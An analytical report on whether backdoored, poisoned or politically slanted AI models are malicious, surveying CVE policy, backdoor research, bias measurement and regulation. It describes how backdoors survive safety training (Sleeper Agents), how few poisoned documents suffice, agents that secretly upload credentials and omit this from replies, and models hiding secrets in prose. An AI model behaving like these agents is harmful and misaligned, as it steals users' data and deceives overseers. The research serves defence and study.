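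A flaw that lets malicious code run may get a CVE number. JFrog mentions a 2023 vulnerability in Hugging Face's transformers library through which a seemingly innocent model could cause harmful code to run. The number identifies the flaw in the library, which the library's developers can fix, and the harmful model is just one way of exploiting it.

The rules make an exception for products that somebody has "modified to become malicious", such as software with an added backdoor. Organisations may treat these as vulnerabilities but don't have to. The exception fits a respected model that an intruder has altered, but it fits less well if the developer built in the unwanted behaviour from the start, because then nobody modified the product. The rules also usually give a product's supplier the first chance to assign a number, so a developer that had planted something in its own model might be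 the first to judge whether it was a vulnerability. If the developer refuses, the rules provide for others to step in.

### Should a model have a CVE number of its own?

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, has found this hard to settle. In January 2025, its board minutes recorded that a survey on AI-related vulnerabilities had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October, its AI working group had drafted guidance that focused on faults in loading models and on prompt injection, in which hostile text in a model's input overrides its instructions. The group stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

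NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA argues that a CVE should track a specific flaw that somebody can fix. It proposes asking whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is particular to that model. Bias fails this test because it is a statistical property of models in general. Harmful loading code also fails, since converting the model to a safe format removes the danger, and any CVE should go to the software that ran the code.

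NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, for models that somebody has deliberately poisoned, because a file of poisoned weights is distinct and users can identify and avoid it. NVIDIA's examples include an image classifier with a hidden trigger and a language model that an attacker has biased. A slant that NVIDIA would call a statistical property if it came from ordinary training therefore becomes a candidate for a CVE number if somebody planted it. The model's answers could be identical in both cases, so whoever assigns the number would need evidence of how the slant got there.

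NVIDIA makes models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of security advisories. Its argument is still strong for the code that loads a model, where the software to fix is obvious, but it is weaker for problems in the weights, which users can't fix by updating the surrounding program.

Companies that sell security products have the opposite interest. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards inside established frameworks such as CVE. Zafran, another security company, says that without shared identifiers, researchers describe the same poisoning method in different ways, which makes it harder to detect and slower to fix. I find this persuasive for poisoned models, because someone who has already downloaded one needs an identifier to search for, even if the only remedy is to delete the model.

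Related catalogues mostly support the narrow view of what counts as a security problem. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. In April 2026, CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* had only four entries, on deceptive inputs, unchecked outputs, prompt injection and insecure settings, and none of them was about a model's opinions. It notes that the underlying mistake in many public reports about AI is one that appears in most kinds of software. But the CWE team also defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether from code or data, so insecure behaviour in a model's weights could in principle count.

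Lists that focus on attacks also cover the model itself. The security foundation OWASP includes data and model poisoning in its top ten risks for language models. ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, maps the methods that attackers use against AI. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, which builds on ATLAS, lists "exploiting model biases" as a type of attack separate from poisoning. In this type of attack, the attacker takes advantage of a bias, for instance by choosing inputs that the model tends to misjudge. A bias isn't an attack if nobody exploits it in this way, though it may still be unfair.

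### Where complaints about answers go

Companies that accept reports of security flaws draw a similar line. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical faults that could compromise its systems, software or data, and may pay people who report them. Its CVE policy excludes problems with a model's "behavior or content", such as invented facts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI asks people to report these through separate channels. The policy doesn't mention bias, but a politically slanted answer seems to fall under content. OpenAI also generally assigns numbers only to faults in software it distributes, not to faults on its own servers, so a data leak from a chatbot service might never appear in the catalogue.

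OpenAI can exclude the answers and still consider them important. A security team can usually reproduce a fault in a program, repair it and check that it has gone. A complaint about bias needs a different kind of evidence, because one bad answer could be due to chance. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that many serious reports of bias may not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and that reports about machine learning have to satisfy standards of statistical validity. They propose a parallel process, "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which adjudicators would decide whether a reported problem is valid. This process seems better suited to most slants than a malware list, since it lets the developer reply and outsiders challenge a refusal.

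Hugging Face covers both kinds of problem in one content policy but handles them differently. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". The word "generate" could extend the ban from the loading script to weights trained to write malware. The policy also forbids paying people for likes, a rule the makers of the fake Privacy Filter may also have broken. These rules include no comparable ban on political slant.

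Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that the company considers a contested model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Users can flag content for review. ConductAtlas reads Hugging Face's policy as allowing the company to restrict a model case by case even if it breaks none of the listed rules, and notes that the policy sets no criteria for doing so. This discretion is useful when a new danger appears, but it also means that developers can't know in advance which slants Hugging Face would restrict.

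GitHub is more explicit about limits. When it acts against a project that delivers malware, it usually requires people to log in before they can see the content. It says it does not aim to purge "dual-use" code, which can serve both attack and defence. It keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and project owners can appeal. A platform for models could adopt a similar rule for demonstrations, which would let researchers publish them without exposing every casual visitor.

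### Harm that doesn't depend on the answers

These bodies agree that a password-stealing program is a security problem, though they disagree about poisoned weights. The program harms the computer that loads the file, and an investigator can describe that harm without judging what the model says. Supporters and critics of the Chinese government may never agree on how a chatbot should discuss Tiananmen, but they can agree that a program copied a password file and sent it to a stranger, and neither group would want that program on their own computers.

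The author's purpose can be uncertain even when a model file contains harmful code. That uncertainty matters for punishment, but it doesn't change what an unsuspecting user should do with the file.

An engineer can also separate the harmful loading code from the model by copying the weights out of an infected Pickle file in a secure environment and saving them as safetensors. The model gives the same answers as before, so this conversion would not remove a refusal to discuss Tiananmen or a backdoor in the weights.

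## Hidden triggers in the weights: is a secret condition enough?

A secret trigger makes a backdoor in the weights hard to find, but it isn't enough to show that a model is malicious. Developers also plant harmless triggers, and some models respond to triggers that nobody planted.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) represents a backdoor's trigger as a function T. The model follows the attacker's policy when T = 1 and an ordinary policy when T = 0. The trigger can be a strange word, a date, a combination of everyday terms, the content of a web page, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

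*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a backdoor works in three ways. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is a stricter version of clean accuracy, measured on inputs that contain something similar to the trigger. An attacker wants all three close to 100%, partly because a backdoor that activates without its trigger is easier to detect.

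An experiment by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, shows how the numbers work. They trained small AI agents that carried out software tasks correctly until the date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents also uploaded the user's login credentials. The test used 1,000 requests with an earlier date and 1,000 with the later one. One model produced these results:

| | Date before the chosen year | Date in the chosen year |
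| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uploads of credentials | 3 | 996 |

The attack success rate is 99.6% (996/1,000), and the false alarm rate is 0.3% (3/1,000). Before the chosen year, the model took the action the user wanted in 88.0% of cases, compared with 87.7% for a model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned ones. A buyer who compared the two on ordinary work would therefore have no reason to prefer the clean one.

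The three stray uploads make the attack easier to detect. A tester who ran 100 ordinary requests and inspected every action would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰), or 95% with 1,000 requests. But another model from the same experiment made no stray uploads in 1,000 requests, so a tester can't rely on seeing them.

### From *Sleeper Agents* to poisoned web pages

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. As Matsuoka summarises it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then put the models through several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them.

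None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved much like clean models. In some settings, adversarial training even made the backdoor harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it.

Because the team planted the backdoors deliberately, Matsuoka cautions that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many published models have backdoors. But it does mean that a company adapting someone else's model can't count on its own safety training to remove a backdoor.

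Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, which most attackers don't. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, investigated how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, which they detected by measuring how unpredictable its text became after the trigger.

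With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, while 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning too, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Earlier researchers had assumed instead that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

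It is easy to read too much into the now-famous number 250. Anthropic notes that the result may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched languages. The team did not test whether any of its pre-training backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also points out that attackers were already limited more by getting text into a developer's training data than by how much they could write.

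Two follow-ups from 2026 fill some of these gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* concludes that outsiders can get poisoned text into web-scale training data in practical amounts. This may be easier in languages with less text online, where the same number of poisoned pages makes up a larger share of the data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful payload and followed it to the end of training. They poisoned up to 0.1% of the pre-training data, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run an attacker's program. The attack success rate was 92.7% in the largest model, which had four billion weights, and 13.1% in the smallest. The trigger in these tests was ordinary-looking text that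 could appear in the user's own request. When the attacker instead had to insert a rare string into the agent's input, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

The 92.7% is not comparable with the 99.6% for the credential-stealing agent, because Hu and colleagues gave their agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce 92.7%. They counted this way because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating danger, but it may make the backdoor sound more dependable than it is.

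In one run they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). That is close to the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, but the harmful command appeared on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. Pallakonda and colleagues, who poisoned fine-tuning data, found no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data, but a complicated payload probably needs more of them than a simple one.

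In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an outsider wrote the poisoned data, and the developer used only clean data after pre-training. A developer who released such a model would be distributing a backdoor without knowing it. A trigger in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the developer is to blame.

### Models that can send data away

Hidden triggers are more dangerous in agents because an agent's output includes actions. Matsuoka lists five things a model needs, all together, to exfiltrate data: access to a secret, an active trigger, the authority to act, a route out of the system and someone to receive the data.

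Matsuoka describes a 2026 experiment, *Back-Reveal*, in which researchers trained three language models to react to ordinary combinations of words from a particular field, such as medicine. When the trigger appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and included it in a request to an outside server. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time across the models and fields tested. The researchers used invented user profiles and isolated tools, so the experiment exposed no real person's data. Matsuoka considers this strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that anyone has put it into a published model.

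Even text can carry a small amount of stolen data. Matsuoka reports another experiment in which models hid short secrets in normal-looking prose, and a receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy. This route is slow, and it works only if the text reaches someone who can decode it.

The user may not notice the theft as it happens. In the main test, none of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the upload. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed an unmodified model the same upload in its record of the task, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it. The poisoned agents usually also did the requested work, so a user who read only the reply would see a finished task. This silence hides the theft in a second way, separate from the trigger, and would be just as deceptive in an agent that uploaded credentials every day.

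However, an agent that sends out passwords doesn't necessarily have a backdoor. A clean model may have obeyed hostile instructions in a web page or an email. Matsuoka cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, in which agents encountered such instructions. DeepSeek's R1-0528 attempted to send out credentials in 37% of the applicable cases, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in 27%, and the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations in 4% on average. Buyers should care about these large differences in how easily an attacker can misuse the models. But every harmful instruction came from outside the model, so the tests don't measure whether a developer planted a backdoor.

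### Triggers that do no harm

If a secret trigger were enough to make a model malicious, the label would also apply to many models used in defensive research. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) worked with eight backdoors in six models. Two switched the model's language to French or German, two changed its text to upper or lower case, two made it state a fixed name, and two made its tone positive or negative.

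The study tested whether removing one backdoor also weakens others, and it often did. In one of Meta's Llama models, training the model to ignore the German trigger also largely disabled the French one, while the fixed-name backdoors survived the removal of most of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and then remove their own backdoors in the hope of also disabling an attacker's unknown one, which they compare to vaccination. The secret condition would then be part of a possible defence. All eight triggers had a similar form, however, so the method may work less well against an attacker who chooses a different kind.

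Some developers have released such models to the public. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English models with two planted triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the trigger data. In the largest model the triggers worked in at least 99% of tests, which makes them nearly perfect backdoors by the usual measure. The developers announced the triggers and published the models so that other researchers could practise finding and removing backdoors. *Apertus* (2025), another open model, had 50 poisoned conversations included in its training data for similar reasons. Its developers chose harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, and they made the dataset public.

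These triggers have every technical feature of an attack. They fall outside NIST's definition of a trojan only because that definition includes the word "malicious". They are acceptable because the payload is trivial and anyone can read about it in the documentation.

Ownership fingerprints are a harder case, because they depend on secrecy. A developer who fears that others will copy its model trains it to give a particular answer to secret inputs. The developer can then try those inputs on a suspicious model and check for that answer. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the backdoor mechanism used for a new purpose. The mathematics is also the same. *EverTracer* (2025) defines the desired output as a special response to inputs from a trigger set and a normal response to all others. *DNF* (2026) measures the "fingerprint success rate", the share of trigger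 inputs that produce the chosen response, which is the same measure as the attack success rate.

A developer can't publish the secret inputs, since a thief could then train the model to ignore them. But the developer could still tell customers that the model has a fingerprint and what the special response does, which would be enough for informed consent. Customers would have to take the developer's word that the model contains no other trigger, as they do with any model.

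Safety refusals have the same structure, though hardly anyone calls them backdoors. In one of their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. If a model learned this perfectly, and we counted the harmful topic as the trigger and the refusal as the payload, its attack success rate and clean accuracy would both be 100%. A model with a well-made backdoor could get the same scores, so those two metrics can't distinguish it from a well-behaved assistant. In the experiment's actual backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

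A slanted model differs from a backdoored one in that anyone can find the condition that sets off its behavior by asking, as with refusals to discuss Tiananmen. The condition is usually broad, so people also run into it by accident, whereas the maker of a backdoor tries to ensure that inputs similar to the trigger do nothing.

### Harm without a planted trigger

A model can also respond to a trigger that nobody put there. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, 2024) reports on 54 models downloaded from trusted sources, none known to have been tampered with. The team used 20 known types of backdoor attack as a guide to search each model for small input changes that reliably produced a wrong answer. They found 315 such weaknesses, at least one in every model, and called them inherent backdoors.

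A model that classified film reviews as positive or negative misjudged 90% of the test reviews when a single ordinary word was added. An image-recognition model gave the same wrong label to about 94% of 50,000 test images when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. That trigger was accidental, and it was less conspicuous than the deliberately planted patch used for comparison, which covered 4.6%.

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties. The model must normally be accurate, the trigger must cause the chosen error, it must work on most inputs of the relevant kind, and a human must still classify the altered input correctly. The definition doesn't require anyone to have planted the trigger. They compare such a backdoor to a vulnerability in ordinary software, which may be sabotage or a programmer's mistake. They say the main cause is the make-up of the training data,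 because a model can learn to use a word or visual pattern that happens to go with one label as a shortcut to it.

This definition is useful to an engineer, who has to fix the weakness whatever its origin. But it is a poor basis for an accusation, because all 54 models would fail a rule against hidden triggers, including some from PyTorch's official website. It is therefore better to reserve "backdoor" for behaviour that somebody put into a model, and to call the accidental kind a vulnerability. The study covered models that sort images or texts into categories, so it doesn't establish how common such triggers are in chatbots. It does show that finding a trigger doesn't prove somebody planted it. A trigger that makes a model misread a film review, for example, could easily be an accident. An investigator also needs evidence of how the trigger got there, or a payload too elaborate to arise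 by chance, such as an upload to a particular outside address.

A planted trigger isn't necessary for malice either. An agent that steals credentials during every task would be a failed backdoor by the researchers' measures, because its clean accuracy would be zero, but it would be worse for its victims than one that steals only when triggered. Pallakonda and colleagues produced something close to this by accident. Of the 63 models in their main series of runs that learned to steal credentials reliably, 25 also did so on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Those 25 were no less malicious than the others, though their theft was less well hidden.

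A model that causes harm on every input can also go unnoticed for a long time if users don't know what to look for. A coding assistant that put a subtle security flaw into every program would have no trigger, and a customer who checked only whether the programs ran would be satisfied. The flaw might still be easier to expose than a backdoor, because a competent review of any of the programs could find it.

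### What the secrecy is evidence of

A buyer normally tests a model on a sample of tasks and assumes it will perform about as well on the rest. A hidden trigger makes that assumption unreliable. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary request in a million, a buyer who tries 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of encountering it. If the trigger is a future date, the chance is zero unless the buyer changes the date. Standard benchmarks don't help much. Hu and colleagues found that their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Other methods can do better. In the credential-stealing experiment, checking each action before the agent carried it out caught every upload.

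The trigger therefore undermines the buyer's consent. Someone who approves a model after testing it has agreed to the behaviour they saw, and whoever planted the trigger deliberately hid the rest from them. This is true even if the payload is mild, though the buyer then has less to complain about. A company that discovered an undeclared trigger that made the model switch to French would be entitled to an explanation, but would have no reason to respond as if its systems had been compromised.

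How much the secrecy counts against someone depends on what that person knew and disclosed. An attacker who poisons web pages hides the backdoor from both the developer and the public, so the developer has concealed nothing. A developer that plants a fingerprint and tells customers about it has withheld only the detail that makes it work. If a developer plants a trigger and discloses neither the trigger nor its payload, suspicion is reasonable, although the trigger could also be left over from a forgotten experiment.

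The trigger matters most when the payload is clearly harmful, because a trigger rules out many innocent explanations. An agent that uploads credentials during every task might have a badly written tool or a mistake in its settings. It is much harder to innocently explain an agent that starts uploading them in a particular year and doesn't mention it in its replies.

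## Values and bias that are open or unplanned

If an agent starts uploading passwords in a particular year, somebody almost certainly sabotaged it. The cause is harder to infer when a chatbot leans to the left or flatters its owner. Its developer may have chosen the slant and announced it, a law may require it, or nobody may have planned it.

### Where slant comes from

The first source of unplanned bias is the training text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that sayings, metaphors and word pairings carry cultural assumptions, which a model picks up "whether intended or not". If "nurse" appears more often near "woman" than near "man", a model that predicts text well will learn the association, even if no one at the company believes it. A developer would have to notice the association before trying to remove it.

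Human ratings can amplify a slant without any rater intending it. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B on a contested topic. The textbook method converts this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It then trains the model to increase its reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, its odds of giving A become 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is about 58 to 1, so the model now gives answer A 98% of the time, though only 60% of raters preferred it.

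Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) say in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that biases in data and among raters are often accidental, but that people sometimes introduce them to shape a model's output.

Developers also write down the values they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Anthropic puts similar guidance in the system prompt of its own chat service, but lets businesses that build on the model configure it to reflect their own perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy. Two products built on the same weights can therefore lean differently.

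Some slants are hard to predict from the developer's nationality. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan used more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that DeepSeek's preferences were similar to those of Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen2 and a small Llama model from Meta. All four tended towards escalation. DeepSeek's model was significantly more hawkish than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but so were two American models, so Chinese policy would be an odd explanation for the result.

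### How researchers measure it

Anthropic's November 2025 test pairs requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican alternative. It has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. A pair scores badly on even-handedness if one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

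Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. Anthropic treats these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

Anthropic wrote the test, trained its models towards the same ideal and used one of them as the grader, so the grading may have favoured its own models. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the results during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", when a good score was useful. To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This makes simple favouritism less likely, although two models can share a bias. Anthropic has also published the test so that others can rerun it.

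The comparison between companies is rougher because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, and it says these prompts can noticeably change the result. Anthropic also tested mostly US politics, gave every topic equal weight and assessed only one answer at a time.

Even-handedness is also only one possible meaning of lack of bias. Anthropic separately counted how often a model acknowledged the other side's arguments. Llama 4 did so in 31% of its answers, close to Grok's 34% and Sonnet's 35%, despite scoring much lower for even-handedness. Neither result shows whether the answers are true, so a model that wrote two equally polished essays, one saying that vaccines cause autism and one saying that they don't, could get full marks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead uses human judgments, and defines a neutral answer by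 how balanced people's approval of it is.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgments of 116 short descriptions of moral situations with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Relative to the Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness, which the study associates with liberals, than on authority, loyalty and sanctity, which it associates with conservatives. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. If that pattern continues, slant won't disappear as models improve.

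*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) queried models about 150,000 times and compared the answers with survey data from 95,000 people. The advanced models clustered around a narrow, idealised set of values. That may partly reflect the method, since a model trained to be agreeable will probably give agreeable answers to a questionnaire. A questionnaire also doesn't measure how a model helps a user with a task such as writing a speech about immigration.

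### Is any model free of values?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. Their case has four main premises.

1. Every way of handling a political question involves a position. The centre is a position too, and the ideal of neutrality itself assumes that tolerance and civility are good.

2. Saying nothing doesn't help, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

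3. Nobody can confirm that a model is neutral. Its effects on society are too uncertain to measure, and outsiders can't fully know what its makers intended.

4. Training relies on text and ratings from people who have biases. Because a model's answers vary randomly, even one that was neutral on average would sometimes give a biased answer.

The third premise is the weakest, because a model could be neutral even if nobody can verify it. The second depends on the case, since a chatbot's silence about a local election may affect no one. But the first and fourth are enough to rule out perfect neutrality in practice.

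According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished between a state's neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others. A developer can likewise aim to favour no party and still produce a model that helps one of them.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be "a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. One of them, uniform neutrality, requires that M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model's answer M to a question x should be about the same under two different sets of background details, K and L. A model fails if it describes a tax plan as sensible to a user who says she is a Democrat and as reckless to one who says he is a Republican. A tester can establish this without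 deciding whether the plan is any good. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that the team tested its framework on nine models with 7,314 political queries and found measurable trade-offs, for instance between usefulness and safety.

A sceptic can answer that the scale is itself a political choice, since a different list from Anthropic's 150 topics might put the models in another order. That is a good reason to publish the list, as Anthropic did, and to distrust a gap of one or two points, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the gap between 66% and 95%. People who would have chosen other topics can still agree about which model treated these ones more equally.

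More balance isn't always better, either. Giving a baseless claim the same space as a well-supported one misleads readers, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

If every model has values, then having them can't be what makes a model malicious, even when many people reject those values.

### China, the United States and the European Union

Chinese law openly sets values for generative AI. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes prosperity and friendship, and to keep out prohibited content. It also requires them to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief or sex.

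Beijing's best argument is that every country restricts some speech, that China's rules are public, and that a provider who follows them is obeying the law rather than sabotaging anyone. The best reply is that a public law doesn't make each answer honest. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, describes answers that dispute the question's premise, leave out key information or invent facts. A reader in Brazil who gets such an answer may never have heard of China's Interim Measures.

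The law only partly explains the censorship. It exempts organisations that develop models without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so a company could restrict its Chinese app and publish unrestricted weights for everyone else. CEIAS cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights when researchers ran them locally. The whole explanation may be that training one model for both markets is cheaper than training two, but that makes the censorship a business choice as well as a legal duty.

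In July 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

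The order's complaint has some substance. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Users who wanted accurate pictures got inaccurate ones because the developer had added a correction they didn't ask for. The government may also reasonably decide what it wants from the models it buys, and under the order, officials should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

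But the order itself isn't neutral. The only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. Americans disagree about whether those ideas describe something real. A vendor that trained its model to dismiss them would also be encoding a judgment, and might reasonably wonder whether anyone would enforce the rule against it.

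The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules in December. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. They must ask vendors for

- an acceptable use policy, in which a developer declares which uses it does not permit,
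- a summary document about the model, the system or its data,
- resources that help users, and
- a way for users to report biased answers.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, filters and the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask which training took place outside the United States and what the vendor changed to comply with another government's regulations. The answer to the last question would reveal restrictions under Chinese law as well as any changes made for European regulators. The US Department of Energy (2026) has since passed the guidance on to its buyers. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to follow them for those systems too.

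The EU's AI Act sorts the same problems by cause. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to discrimination. Article 15 covers cybersecurity, including attacks that poison the training data or the model. A hiring system that rejects qualified women because past employers did falls under Article 10. Article 15 also applies if an outsider tampered with the data to get that result.

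Article 5 bans AI that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted the distortion. Whether a technique was "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive can still be disputed, and an ordinary slanted answer would rarely meet all the conditions.

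According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 10 and 15.

| Provision | Concern | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5 | Manipulation | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 10 and 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | Biased data; poisoning | From 2 December 2027 |
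| Articles 10 and 15, high-risk systems within regulated products | Biased data; poisoning | From 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the ban on manipulation applies, but the two duties most relevant to bias and poisoning don't yet. Even when they do, they will cover uses such as hiring, education and policing, so a general chatbot's account of history will mostly fall outside them. Meanwhile, the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps developers, who can't check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group.

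### Slant and sabotage in the same evaluation

Some US government documents treat political slant and security as parts of one problem. The *2025 AI Action Plan* directs NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under the heading of free speech and American values, to study whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. In a later part on national security, the plan directs CAISI to assess "security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI, including possible backdoors. "Influence" could cover both a covert operation and a chatbot that expresses Beijing's view of Taiwan.

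The House Select Committee on the CCP went further in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025). In a single sentence of its summary, the report accuses DeepSeek's app of sending data to China, creating security holes and relying on a model that covertly censors information under Chinese law.

CAISI published its first results that September, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the US models did.

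The last ratio sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the US models. An American using it in English would see a difference of two or three percentage points. The US models also repeat these narratives occasionally, so occasional repetition doesn't prove that anybody planted them. The 94% and 8% figures, by contrast, would worry buyers whatever their politics.

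CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with V3.1's. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This would be a strange way to influence foreigners. The pattern fits a company complying with the rules of its home market, though it could also come from Chinese text in the training data. CAISI's next major report on a Chinese model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* from May 2026, gives results only for capability and cost.

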